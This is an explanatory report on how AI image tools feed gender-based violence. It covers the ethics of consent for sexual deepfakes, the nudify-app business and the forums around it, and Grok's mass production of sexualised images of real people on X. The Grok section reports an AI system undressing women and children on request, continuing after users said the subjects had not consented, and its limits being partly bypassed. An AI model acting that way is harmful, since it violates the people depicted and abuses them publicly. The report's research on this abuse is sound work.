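# AI, gender-based violence and consent: where AI systems worsen abuse and where they might help prevent it

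## Gender-based violence, intimate images and what consent covers

Gender-based violence is violence or abuse that is directed at people because of their gender or that falls much more heavily on one gender. It includes rape and other sexual violence, domestic abuse, stalking and online abuse. Men and boys can be victims, but women and girls bear most of it. At least one woman in three experiences physical or sexual violence, according to *AI-powered online abuse*, an explainer from UN Women, the United Nations body for gender equality.

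Some of this abuse is carried out through phones and computers, and the same body defines it broadly. *How AI is Exacerbating Technology-Facilitated Violence Against Women and Girls* (Cerise, Lentz and colleagues, 2025) includes any act "committed, assisted, aggravated or amplified" by digital tools that causes, or is likely to cause, physical, sexual, psychological, social, political or economic harm. The word "assisted" widens the definition most. A man who uses a tracking app to find his former wife's new address and attacks her there has committed technology-facilitated violence, even though the attack itself happened offline.

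Intimate image abuse means making, sharing or threatening to share nude or sexual images of a person without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. Its older forms include filming people with hidden cameras in rented bedrooms, taking photographs up skirts, posting a former partner's private pictures (often called "revenge porn"), and sextortion, which is blackmail with such pictures. A synthetic intimate image, commonly called a sexual deepfake, is a nude or sexual image of a real, identifiable person that someone has made or altered with AI.

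People have faked photographs almost since photography began. Photographers were joining several negatives into one picture by the 1850s, according to Benn (2025) in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, and Victorian portrait studios routinely removed freckles and slimmed waists. The word "deepfake" dates from the autumn of 2017, when a Reddit user with that handle posted videos that put famous actresses' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) compares the technique with Hollywood special effects and finds it new in that it achieves roughly the same result with far less money, time and skill.

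More people can now become victims, too. An abuser once needed a real intimate picture, which he got through trust, theft or a hidden camera, but he can now make a fake one from a school portrait. De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, points out that what the victim did not consent to differs between revenge porn and sexual deepfakes. A victim of revenge porn did not consent to the spread of the footage, and sometimes not to the recording, whereas a victim of a sexual deepfake did not consent to having her face inserted into pornographic material, and there may be no intimate recording of her.

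### What the software does

An image generator is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turn an input into a picture. Developers train it on huge collections of captioned pictures, many gathered from the open web. In a common design called diffusion, they add random noise to the pictures and adjust the parameters until the network can predict which noise to remove. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step until the picture fits a written request, or prompt. It can also start from somebody's photograph, keep the face and repaint the rest. The photograph doesn't show what is under the person's clothes, so the body in a fake nude is a guess based on the bodies in the training pictures.

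As de Ruiter describes the process, the makers of early face swaps instead fed a computer a large amount of footage of one person. One network produced imitations of that person's face, and a second rejected those it could distinguish from real images, until the imitations passed. Actresses were easy targets because hours of film of them were in circulation.

A chatbot runs on a language model, a network that developers train on text to predict the next word or piece of a word. They then train it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Its replies can be fluent but wrong. Many chatbots can also pass requests to an image generator, so a user may be able to alter a photo by typing a single sentence. Companies filter both requests and outputs, but these filters hold only while the company runs the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight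 model, so users can remove the filters.

### What makes consent valid

Most accounts of consent share five conditions, though philosophers and lawyers disagree about the details. European data-protection law requires several of these conditions.

Consent must be freely given. A teenager who sends a nude picture because her boyfriend threatens to leave or hurt her is complying with him rather than consenting. Consent must also be informed, which means the person understands what they are agreeing to and roughly what may follow. It must be specific, so agreeing to one act, purpose or audience does not mean agreeing to another. The person must be able to withdraw consent and must be capable of giving it, which rules out children and anyone who is unconscious. Nobody else can give this consent for them. Benn points out that even a parent, who may agree to a child's surgery, cannot agree to pornography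 of the child.

People can still withdraw consent after sharing an intimate image, but each copy makes that right harder to exercise. Someone who withdraws consent during sex can expect the act to stop at once, whereas someone who regrets sharing a picture may face any number of copies on privately owned devices. Cerise and colleagues note that the copies are hard to find and remove.

### Five things a person may agree to

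Much confusion about intimate images comes from treating consent as a single switch. At least five different permissions are involved.

A person may agree to a sexual act without agreeing to be photographed or filmed. Benn gives the example of spy cameras in holiday rentals that recorded consensual sex without the guests' agreement. A person may also separately agree to the sharing of a picture, with one person or with the world. She may agree to the use of her likeness, meaning her recognisable face, body or voice, in a picture of something that never happened, or to a company training a model on her images.

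The last permission is the one people are least often asked for in any meaningful way. When a website does ask, it usually does so in terms and conditions that almost nobody reads and that few people can refuse without losing a service they need. Benn thinks this is "consent" only in inverted commas, because it is not informed and often not freely given. She also doubts that anyone can give open-ended consent where sex is concerned.

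How much it matters that someone's images were used in training depends on the method. Early face swaps were trained on footage of the victim, so using her images as training data and using her likeness were the same act. A general image generator is trained on an enormous number of images, and her holiday photo may leave no recognisable trace in any output. Benn suggests that if a single pixel from someone's photograph supplies the skin colour in a pornographic picture, the link may be too weak to require that person's consent, though she leaves open where the line falls. A person can still reasonably object to the use of her pictures in training, but her complaint resembles that of a writer whose books were used to train a language model and differs from that of a woman who finds her own face in a pornographic film.

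A woman posts a photograph of herself in a bikini on an open account, and a stranger runs it through a tool that removes the bikini. A defender of the stranger might say that she gave up her say over the picture when she agreed to the photograph and to anyone seeing it. Privacy is a weaker answer to this than it first appears. Benn concedes that the stranger has revealed nothing about her actual private life, because the source picture was public and the naked body is invented. He has instead turned her picture into pornography.

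Benn uses the philosopher Michael Rea's definition, under which an image is pornography if one can reasonably expect most of its intended audience to treat it as such. Rea observed that a nude photograph of Marilyn Monroe was not pornography in *Life* but would have been in *Hustler*. If a change of setting can make an image pornographic, so can adding sexual content, and Benn holds that the new use needs new consent. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at face value*, agrees that making an image public "does not grant blanket permission for any use". The condition that consent be specific already largely supports this conclusion, because the woman gave the third permission and nobody asked her about the fourth.

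The other hard case is whether a face-swap video wrongs the pornographic performer whose body is shown with another woman's face. Nobody recognises the performer, and she agreed to the sex, the filming and the film's release. Rini and Cohen, who borrow the journalist Samantha Cole's word "frankenporn" for these composites, stress that neither woman consented to them. They quote Alia James, a retired performer, who saw in such videos "a complete lack of respect for the porn performers in the movie".

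If only recognisable people had a claim over an image, the performer would have none, because viewers see somebody else. Benn therefore argues that a picture can be "of" a person in two ways. It can look like her, or it can have a material connection to her, as a photograph does because light from her body made it. A blurred photograph of someone's torso is still a photograph of that person, even if she could not pick it out herself. In the same way, the image is still materially connected to the performer when another woman's face replaces hers.

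Benn admits that the idea needs limits. A photographer also has a causal connection to a photograph, as does someone whose handprint in wet paint appears in the background, yet few would say that the picture is of either of them. She concludes that the more an image resembles someone, the stronger that person's claim. That seems right, and it gives the performer a real claim, though a weaker one than that of the woman whose face appears. It also suggests that the performer's claim is weaker with newer tools, because when a generator invents the body, the image isn't built on any single performer's footage. The remaining objection is about training data, and it is shared by everyone whose pictures were used.

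Kirkpatrick considers the reverse case, in which someone hires a body double to re-enact a performer's published scene frame by frame, then puts the performer's own face on the double. The result shows only what she did and published. Kirkpatrick still thinks that the faker wrongs her, and compares him to a creditor who is owed £50, steals the debtor's chequebook and forges a cheque for exactly that amount, even though only the debtor had the right to sign it.

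### The image that nobody else will ever see

Most objections to synthetic intimate images appeal to what happens when other people see them. The Swedish philosopher Carl Öhman removed that part of the story in 2020. A man takes pictures that a woman has put online and has software make a pornographic video of her. The technology comes with two guarantees: she can never find out, and nobody else can ever obtain the video. Öhman called the resulting problem "the pervert's dilemma". It consists of three claims, each plausible alone:

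1. Making a pornographic fake of someone without that person's consent is wrong.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone without that person's consent is normally permissible.
3. Under the two guarantees, no morally relevant difference separates making the fake from having the fantasy.

They cannot all be true. If the fake and the fantasy are morally alike, either both are wrong or neither is.

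Öhman presented the first claim as most people's intuition, and there is now some evidence that it is. Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, asked 315 people in the United States about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves made without their consent. Respondents strongly opposed making such images and opposed sharing them even more, though a widespread intuition may still be mistaken. Few people would give up the second claim, since it would be absurd to need someone's permission to daydream about them.

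The argument depends on the third claim. The guarantees rule out humiliation, blackmail and damage to the woman's reputation. Effort cannot be what separates the fake from a fantasy, because an elaborate fantasy is no worse than an idle one, and a fake may now take a single tap. The fake is a file, but that matters mainly because files leak, and by stipulation this one will not. In real life nobody can offer such guarantees, because phones get lost and many tools run on a stranger's server. One could therefore condemn every actual private fake as reckless, but that objection concerns only the risk of harm. Many people feel that the man has already done something to the woman, even if the file never leaks.

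One solution is to give up the first claim for fakes that stay private. The philosophers Story and Jenkins, writing in 2023, come close to this. They object to distribution because it tampers with a person's social identity, the self that others know and deal with. But in a passage that Kirkpatrick quotes, they say it is "not obvious" that someone who makes a fake and guards it for his own use "does anything inherently wrong". Their position is consistent, but it means treating the reaction of Brigham's respondents to creation itself as either a worry about leaks or a mistake.

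Öhman's own answer was that the sealed fake is no worse than the fantasy when considered as an isolated act between two nameless people, but that the wider practice, in which men overwhelmingly make such images of women, belongs to a system that degrades women as a group. Sexual fantasy as such does not. This explains why a fake of an actress may seem worse than one of a male politician, but it does much less to explain the wrong to the particular woman in the video. Benn accepts that the practice may harm women in general and replies that the person depicted has a complaint of her own, which the argument does not address. Kirkpatrick tests the argument with a rich, white, heterosexual man as the victim. If the sealed fake wrongs him too, gender oppression cannot be the whole explanation.

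Rini and Cohen locate the wrong closer to the maker. They call deepfake pornography "virtual domination" because it makes a specific woman into a thing that does whatever the user orders. Their evidence comes from Reddit forums where users requested particular actresses in particular sex acts as casually, they write, as people order pizza toppings. That description of the forums is hard to dispute, but the forums were public, or nearly so, whereas the sealed video is neither traded nor boasted about. Someone can also imagine a woman doing whatever he likes. If domination lies in his attitude, the fantasy seems to involve it too, which makes the second claim harder to defend. Kirkpatrick adds a variant in which a program picks the victim by lottery and the user never learns who she is, so it is difficult to identify any attitude he has towards her.

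De Ruiter argues that a deepfake violates a right to digital self-representation, under which others may not manipulate realistic digital data of a person's face or voice to show that person in ways he or she would object to. She draws on Kant's duty never to treat people merely as means and on the phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty's idea that people are their bodies and do not simply own them. The second idea helps to explain why women who found themselves in such videos reported wanting to shout "That's not me!" Kirkpatrick objects that a right based on social identity protects only against distribution, since an unseen video changes nobody's view of the woman. This is a little unfair, because the Kantian argument also applies to a video the man keeps to himself, since he is still using her against her will. But de Ruiter herself says that the Kantian argument cannot show what is distinctive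 about deepfakes, and the argument that can show it depends on other people seeing them. At one point she hedges about whether her objection to deepfakes covers footage that nobody shares.

Benn rejects the third claim, arguing that making pornography of someone requires that person's consent, whoever sees it afterwards, and that fantasy differs because it produces no picture. The argument doesn't need evidence that pornography causes harm, which is an advantage because such evidence has been hard to establish. It does assume that sexual images, like sexual acts, create a special requirement for consent. It may also cover more than some readers would like. Benn extends it to wholly synthetic pornography that uses no photograph but is meant to depict a recognisable person, and it is not clear why a pencil drawing made from memory and destroyed the same day would be exempt.

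Kirkpatrick tries to draw that line by arguing that some acts wrong people without harming them. His example is a trespasser who walks through a house, damages nothing and leaves no trace, but still violates the owner's right to decide who comes in. Similarly, he argues, people have an interest in deciding who may use their face and body as raw material for generating new performances. He distinguishes depiction, in which a painter or caricaturist interprets the subject through his own skill, from simulation, in which a deepfake processes the subject's own data. Someone who uses an old yearbook photo to prompt private imagination makes nothing. On his account, the sealed video is therefore impermissible even though the portrait, the cartoon and the daydream are allowed.

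The distinction is clear for an oil painting but less clear for a photorealistic nude that a skilled retoucher spends a week making by hand. The retoucher's skill produced the image, so it seems to count as depiction, but the woman in it is unlikely to be reassured that no algorithm was involved. Kirkpatrick also concedes an "intuition stalemate" with people who see a private fake as another form of fantasy, and he offers his account to those who already think it wrong.

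This leaves the question of why the sexual content matters so much. Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, compares two people who each make and share a fake video of a woman without her consent, one sexual and the other not. Nearly everyone judges the sexual one worse. Both lack consent, so that cannot explain the difference, and something about sex must. But Räsänen argues that anyone who says sex is special will struggle to defend people who sell sexual videos of themselves on OnlyFans, a subscription site, because those sellers treat sex as ordinary work. The argument is a particular problem for Kirkpatrick's view, since a fake video of someone eating an apple uses her face as raw material just as much as a sexual one does.

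The trap is easier to escape than Räsänen allows. Control over one's own sexual exposure can matter more than control over who sees one eat, even if sex is not sacred, private or an expression of love. Räsänen considers a version of this reply, from the philosopher Fiona Woollard, and asks why sexual autonomy should rank above other kinds. Nobody has given a fully satisfying answer. But ranking it higher does not condemn OnlyFans, because a woman who sells videos of herself is exercising the same control that a man takes from her when he makes a fake one.

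## Nudify apps and the forums around them

A nudify tool is an app, website or bot that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude or sexual image. A common technique is inpainting, in which the software identifies the clothes and an image generator repaints only that area. The generator uses the surrounding pixels, so the fake body matches the photograph's skin tone, pose and lighting.

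DeepNude, an app from 2019, could not produce images of men because its training pictures showed only women, as Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian recount in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). Newer tools can also place a person in an invented sexual scene or turn one photograph into a few seconds of video.

Fakes of this kind used to take work. People cut faces out of magazines and taped them onto other bodies, and the joins were obvious. Photo-editing software made better fakes possible, but only for people who knew how to use it. The first face-swap programs also required technical knowledge, so many people who wanted a sexual deepfake commissioned one. On MrDeepFakes, a large site for such videos that closed in May 2025, one buyer praised a seller for delivering within a week from a few photos. A nudify app produces a fake from one photo in a few minutes.

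### What the websites sell

Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues (2025) made the most careful study of these sites in *Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem*. They compiled a list of 24 sites from charities and from "top nudifying apps" articles found through Google. Four had vanished by July 2024, and the researchers went through the other 20 screen by screen, as a new customer would. They uploaded no photographs because they thought it unethical to give pictures of real people to such operators, so the audit covers what the sites advertise, and the tools may work less well than promised.

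Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in undressing women. Nine offered to depict the person in a sexual act. The lowest-priced paid plans averaged $0.31 an image and ranged from $0.06 to $1.00. One site still employed people to make the images with AI tools and charged $20 each, roughly 65 times the average automated price. That gives some idea of what the skilled labour used to cost.

Ten of the sites mentioned in their terms of service that users need the consent of the person in the photo. Seven of those ten also raised consent where a customer would probably see it, during the age check or just before generating an image. No site verified that the person had consented. Even the better sites asked the customer about consent, although only the woman in the photo can consent to the use of her likeness and she isn't there to be asked.

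Nudify tools could have consensual uses, such as making a fake nude of oneself, and Gibson and colleagues describe what supporting those uses would require. Pornography sites already check identity documents, and OnlyFans repeatedly compares sellers' faces with the people in their uploads. A nudify site could do the same, though the company would then hold identity documents alongside the nudes. None of the 20 sites tried this, which suggests that they are not aimed at consenting subjects.

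Five of the sites also sold access to their software, for between $20 and $299, so that other people could open their own nudify sites. Eight ran affiliate programmes, and those that disclosed their terms paid affiliates between 25% and 50% of the revenue from each new customer they referred.

### The supply chain

Ding and colleagues drew on more than a hundred sources to identify 11 kinds of technology that synthetic intimate images depend on, which they grouped into five roles. Training data, models and apps create the images. Social networks, messaging services and dedicated sites distribute them. Forums, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores help people find the tools. Code-sharing platforms and hosting companies keep all of this running, and payment processors bring in the money. They want lawmakers and companies to see which of these technologies a given measure affects,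 since closing one app leaves the others in place for the next app to use.

Ding and colleagues know least about the link between models and apps. They know of no study that traces particular apps to their underlying models, although many of the sites in the 2024 audit referred to open-source models.

More is known about hobbyists, who run open-weight models on their own computers and share what they make. To reproduce a particular woman's likeness, they train a small add-on file called a LoRA, which can take as few as 20 photographs of her. By 2025, the model-sharing platforms Civitai and Hugging Face hosted almost 35,000 add-ons and other model variants that reproduce real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) traced 975 of them to a single user. Civitai also let users post bounties for content they wanted, and *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counted 289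 deepfake requests there that targeted women and 31 that targeted men. Only 24 of those requests were openly sexual, but once a model of someone's face exists, it can be used for any purpose, including making sexual images.

Civitai banned models of real people in the spring of 2025. Users then copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to reporting by the news site 404 Media that Ding and colleagues cite. Such displacement is especially easy when anyone can download and keep the files.

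The commercial sites depend more on other companies. ISD's *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, identified 181 websites that let users upload a photo of a real person and get back a sexual image or video. Together they drew an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. That total probably counts some people more than once, since a man who tries three sites is a visitor to each. ISD also checked which companies' services the sites used:

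| Service | Largest providers, by share of the 181 sites |
|---|---|
| Content delivery and front-end hosting | Cloudflare 58%, Vercel 16% |
| Domain registration | Namecheap 36% |
| Security certificates | Google Trust Services 58%, Let's Encrypt 31% |
| Managing analytics and advertising tags | Google Tag Manager 51% |

A handful of companies could therefore disrupt most of these sites at once. ISD stresses that nothing suggests the companies know what they are supporting, which is plausible because much of this support is automated and some of it is free. It also warns that the same modern web tools let an operator move to another provider quickly. If Cloudflare acted alone, it would probably disrupt the sites only briefly, but several providers acting together would be harder to get around.

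Payment looks like another weak point for these sellers, and in 2025 the attorneys general of 47 US states asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to cut them off. But 17 of the 20 sites in the 2024 audit already took cryptocurrency, and five took nothing else. When ISD followed the payments on 28 sites, it found "pay by card" buttons that led to cryptocurrency intermediaries. The customer sees a familiar Visa screen, but the card company may know little about what he is buying. One site recruited people to accept payments through their personal accounts on apps such as Venmo and advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. At least four of the 28 accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that users of the messaging app Telegram can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores.

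### How customers find the tools

ISD estimated where 161 million visits to the ten busiest sites over three months came from. Just over half were direct, meaning that the visitor typed the address or had saved it. A quarter came from unpaid search results and 16% from links on other websites. Social networks accounted for 3.6%, with YouTube ahead of X and Reddit. The social networks' real share is probably larger, because a visit counts as direct if someone sees a promotion there and types in the address later.

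Nudify apps are heavily promoted on social media. ISD found identical ads for one tool posted more than 600 times to UK users of Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025, despite a commitment by Meta, which owns both, to act against such ads. On X, 3,674 accounts posted links to a single tool more than 7,000 times, often under pictures of women in bikinis and in one case of a visibly underage girl.

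Search engines are an even easier route to nudify apps. Google, Bing and Yahoo all returned links to them on the first page of results for simple searches. When ISD asked six chatbots for a list of the apps, all six refused, including Grok, whose own sexualised images of women had caused a scandal on X that winter. So refusal is technically possible, though it is easier for a chatbot writing one answer than for a search engine indexing the whole web.

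### App stores and revenue

The largest revenue figure for nudify apps, $117 million, comes from the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group. In January 2026 it reported 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with a combined 705 million downloads worldwide. Apple and Google take part of the revenue.

The group counted any app that could digitally undress women and show them "completely or partially naked or clad in a bikini or other minimal clothing", whatever people used it for. A general photo editor that will put a woman in a bikini on request would qualify, and the total would include all its downloads and income, even those from people who only made ordinary edits. Revenue averaged about 17 cents a download. The data do not show how much of the $117 million people spent on undressing women.

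Ding and colleagues report a narrower estimate from Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. Indicator audited 85 nudify websites and put the business at over $36 million. One site that ISD examined claims to have paid affiliates more than $2.6 million in commissions of up to 40% of revenue. If the claim is true, affiliates alone brought that site at least $6.5 million in sales.

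Apple and Google removed dozens of apps after the January report. ISD still found nudify apps in both stores in March 2026, but the same searches returned nothing in June. This is a real success, but searches for words such as "undress" miss face-swap and clothes-changing apps that don't advertise the nudify function, and forum users recommend those apps to one another.

### Suing the makers

Some authorities and companies have sued the makers of nudify tools. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudify sites in August 2024, and in June 2025 Meta sued a Hong Kong company that had advertised such apps on its platforms. Arkansas has since given its attorney general power to sue the provider or developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the generator lacked reasonable safeguards.

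The main difficulty is finding a defendant. The registration records of 80% of the 181 domains hide the owner. ISD identified 14 companies, none of which was registered in a single jurisdiction with transparent ownership. One of the busiest sites belongs to a company registered in Belize and in England, partly at a residential address in Norwich. Its terms of service specify Estonian law, and one entity collects the money while another provides the service.

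There are fewer operators than sites. Among the 28 sites it studied closely, ISD found at least 12 groups of domains that appeared to share an owner, based mostly on identical site icons. A successful suit could therefore close several sites at once. But the operators seem to keep spare domains for this situation, so a plaintiff who wins against one address may have to sue again over the next.

### Who does what on the forums

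Forums supply free images, technical help and an audience, which the commercial sites do not. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) examines 282,154 comments from a board on 4chan, where most people post anonymously, and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit communities, all from June to November 2025. The researchers read samples to identify the roles people play, and trained software to label the rest of the 4chan comments.

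Makers produce and post the images, and requesters ask for images or tools. Educators write guides and answer technical questions, while socialisers praise, chat and repost. Veterans are long-standing members who know the community's history, and some steer others towards private encrypted groups. Promoters, who are more common on Reddit, advertise commercial apps. About two-thirds of the Reddit users who mentioned such an app also posted a referral link, which typically earns them free credits when someone signs up. One of the 3,683 posts about these apps contained the word "consent".

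The educators may matter most. They wrote only 1.3% of the 4chan posts, but 40 of the 71 named users who began making images during the study had previously interacted with one. Medeiros and colleagues conclude that measures against teaching and tool-sharing might deter more than measures against images alone. The evidence for this is limited. Over 95% of posts were anonymous, so the analysis is based on 391 named users. They also don't report how many people who never made an image had talked to an educator, so it is hard to tell whether the teaching led people to make images or whether people who were already keen asked more questions.

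In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a different 4chan board, one for adult requests. They collected 41 days of threads from January to March 2026 and used software to identify the sexual images, then to separate the AI-made ones from the real ones. They checked 200 videos, found that over 98% were AI-made sexual content, and counted all 8,203 videos in that category. In total, they counted 24,105 AI-made sexual images and videos.

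On this board a requester posts a woman's photograph, and a maker may reply with a fake. Sixty-one named makers produced about a fifth of all items, and the busiest produced 780. One maker accepted only requests for fakes of people the requester knew in real life, and others asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester. Those details tie the fake to an identifiable person, which makes it more useful to anyone who wants to harass her.

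Some requesters intend that. In the 4chan posts that ISD read, one user wanted a fake nude of a woman so that he could "leak" it into her group chat while she was, in his words, "at the peak of her instability". He wanted her to see it, whereas the video in the pervert's dilemma is kept private.

### Have the targets changed?

Cui and colleagues found that 55.8% of the items showed people who were not celebrities. They compare this with 4.7% "in prior studies" and conclude that nudification has spread from public figures to people in users' own social circles. If they are right, this is the most important finding in this literature, so the comparison should be examined closely.

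The 4.7% appears once, in the paper's abstract, without a source. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024) is the obvious candidate, since the paper discusses it at length, but its figure is 14%. It looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often in the site's videos and found that 271 of them fell far below the site's own minimum following for a celebrity. It also reports that 95.3% of the 1,942 were women, which leaves 4.7% who were not, though the match may be a coincidence. Until its source is known, the 4.7% is not reliable enough to cite as the share of victims who are private individuals.

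A comparison with 14% would be fairer but still poor. MrDeepFakes banned videos of private people, so it is surprising that the site had any. The MrDeepFakes study covered only the most frequent targets, whereas a private person is likely to appear only once or twice. It also counted people, while the 4chan study counted files. MrDeepFakes required at least 100,000 followers on most platforms, but Cui and colleagues counted anyone with more than 10,000 as a celebrity, which makes their share of private people lower than it would be under the MrDeepFakes rule. On the other hand, their software had to recognise a face to call someone a celebrity. It was right on 88% of test images and probably misclassified some minor celebrities as private people, which would raise that share.

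The best evidence that the venue matters comes from two 4chan boards, studied using data collected only months apart. On the earlier board, Medeiros and colleagues labelled 6,098 posts as requests about celebrities and 190 as requests about private people. On the later one, the adult-requests board, Cui and colleagues found that about three-quarters of 16,876 requests concerned private people. Technology cannot have changed enough between November and January to explain the difference. Part of the gap is due to method, since Medeiros and colleagues analysed only text, and the word "please" posted with a photograph does not reveal whom the photograph shows. They gave neither label to most of the image requests on their board. But the boards also differ in purpose. Users of the earlier one shared guides and add-on files for making images of famous women, while the later one invited users to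 bring a photo of anyone they liked.

So the choice of site probably explains much of the jump from 4.7% to 55.8%, and could explain most of it. It is still credible that private people are now easier targets, because that claim doesn't depend on the comparison. A tool that needs hours of footage, or even 20 good photographs, is easier to use against actresses, but one that needs a single photograph works equally well on a colleague. When a board lets people ask for anyone, most of them ask for someone who isn't famous. The speed of this change is unknown because nobody has yet counted the same board in the same way at two dates.

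## Grok and sexualised images of real people on X

Nudify sites and 4chan boards serve people who seek them out, but at the end of 2025 a similar tool became available inside X, the social network formerly called Twitter, to users who had only come to read posts. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns X. Anyone who tags Grok's X account in a post can get a public reply. From December 2024, Premium subscribers could use Grok to edit pictures, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*, and X opened image generation to everyone a year later.

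### From the launch to the restrictions

Newswav reported that X gave its users a feature for altering real photographs on 29 December 2025. Two days later Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026), a New York Times investigation, that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between 31 December and 8 January, about fourteen times as many as in the previous nine days. Many users told Grok to undress women and children in ordinary photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually. "I didn't give you my permission," one woman wrote on 5 January about a picture of herself. The next day X's head of product announced, without mentioning the images, that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in the company's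 history.

On 8 January (9 January in some reports) X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell significantly. On 14 January it announced that it had stopped all users from prompting the account for "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) describes a narrower promise that Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal.

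These limits only partly worked. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then ignored most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The limits did not apply to Grok's separate app and website, and researchers told CyberScoop that they could easily make more graphic images there than on X. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said that the people in them had not consented. Some nudify sites at least tell customers, in their small print, to get consent.

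### One public reply

*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) describes four steps that an abuser used to take: finding a capable tool, obtaining and uploading a photo of the woman, generating the fake in private, and publishing it somewhere else. Each step took some effort, and he could stop after any of them. On X, a single reply under a woman's photo replaces all four steps, because the tool is part of the network, the photo is often already there, and Grok posts its answer publicly.

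This means that making an image also publishes it. The philosophers' example of a sealed video, which only its maker will ever see, therefore does not apply to a public thread on X. The woman has consented neither to the use of her likeness nor to the publication of the image, and she may well be among the first to see it. Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, the founder of MuslimGirl.com, says she found such images in early January beneath a photo she had posted of herself in a fur coat and hijab. Her lawsuit alleges that several accounts had asked Grok for them in the comments, according to Bot Mutiny's *Amani Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI and X Corp. Over Alleged Grok Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

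A nudify site gives its customer a file and he decides what to do with it, but on X the company's own account posts the image. This difference has become a central point in the lawsuits.

### How many images?

The highest estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit. It used AI to help classify a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced over about 11 days from 29 December. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the nonprofit judged 12,995 of them (65%) to be sexualised and extrapolated this to 3,002,712 of roughly 4.6 million images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* puts the rate at about 190 a minute.

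The 65% depends far more on the definition of "sexualised" than on chance, which would shift the figure by less than one percentage point in a sample this large. The Center called an image sexualised if it showed a woman, man or child in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual.

Conger and colleagues made a separate, deliberately low estimate. They took 525,000 images that Grok had posted from 1 to 7 January, used one AI model to find those containing women and another to pick out the sexual ones, and checked a selection by eye. They classed at least 41% of the images as sexualised images of women. Applying that share to the 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January gives 1.8 million. This estimate is compatible with the earlier one, since it leaves out pictures of men and uses a cautious threshold.

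Neither count could measure consent, because both teams classified pictures, and nobody can tell from a picture of a woman in a bikini whether she consented to it, or sometimes even whether she is a real person. Musk's bikini picture, which he posted himself, meets the Center's definition of a sexualised image. The figure of three million therefore covers all sexualised images, whether or not they were consensual. The requests that journalists and victims described suggest that a great many were non-consensual.

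The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled them up to an estimate of about 23,000. Because the count is small, the true figure could by chance be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000, even if the Center classified every picture correctly. The 23,000 figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, although *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Some of the pictures may also fall short of the legal definition of abuse material, because the Center's category includes swimwear, but even a small fraction of 23,000 would be very serious.

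Reports differ on how many sexually suggestive images the researcher Genevieve Oh found. Indicator reported about 6,700 in a 24-hour period, while Al-Khatahtbeh's complaint cites Bloomberg for 6,700 an hour, based on Oh's 24-hour analysis. The hourly figure is much more likely to be right, because the New York Times estimate works out at more than 8,000 an hour.

Conger and colleagues compare the episode with MrDeepFakes, a site devoted to fakes that hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The comparison is loose because the Grok figures count still pictures, and fakes could not be identified among them. The difference in scale is still striking, given that the Grok figures cover only nine days.

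### What the Delft researchers counted

Fontana and colleagues studied the weeks after the restrictions. After X refused their request for data under the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on large online platforms, they set up ten accounts that visited the page of Grok's public replies at random times each day and saved the latest exchanges. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026 they collected about 2 million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of these, and the images were still retrievable in 50,041.

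An open-weight model, Qwen3.5, analysed each of those conversations and compared the pictures in them. It flagged 2,643 in which a user had explicitly asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok had produced one. One person checked each of these by hand and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of all the conversations analysed. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Excluding these lowers the share to 2.94%.

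That last step is the closest any of these counts comes to measuring consent, but it is only a proxy. A man can write "make my top shorter" under a photo of his former girlfriend, and someone who writes "her" may have the woman's permission. Such permission seems unlikely to account for many of the 1,469 remaining cases.

Another weakness is that pictures were missing from 1,436 conversations, and X may have removed some of them for being abusive. Even if all of these conversations had involved abuse, the share would still be below 6%. The labels also depended on judgement. Three of the researchers labelled the same 200 conversations and sometimes disagreed about whether a person was real or whether a picture was intimate, and only one person made the final decisions on the full set.

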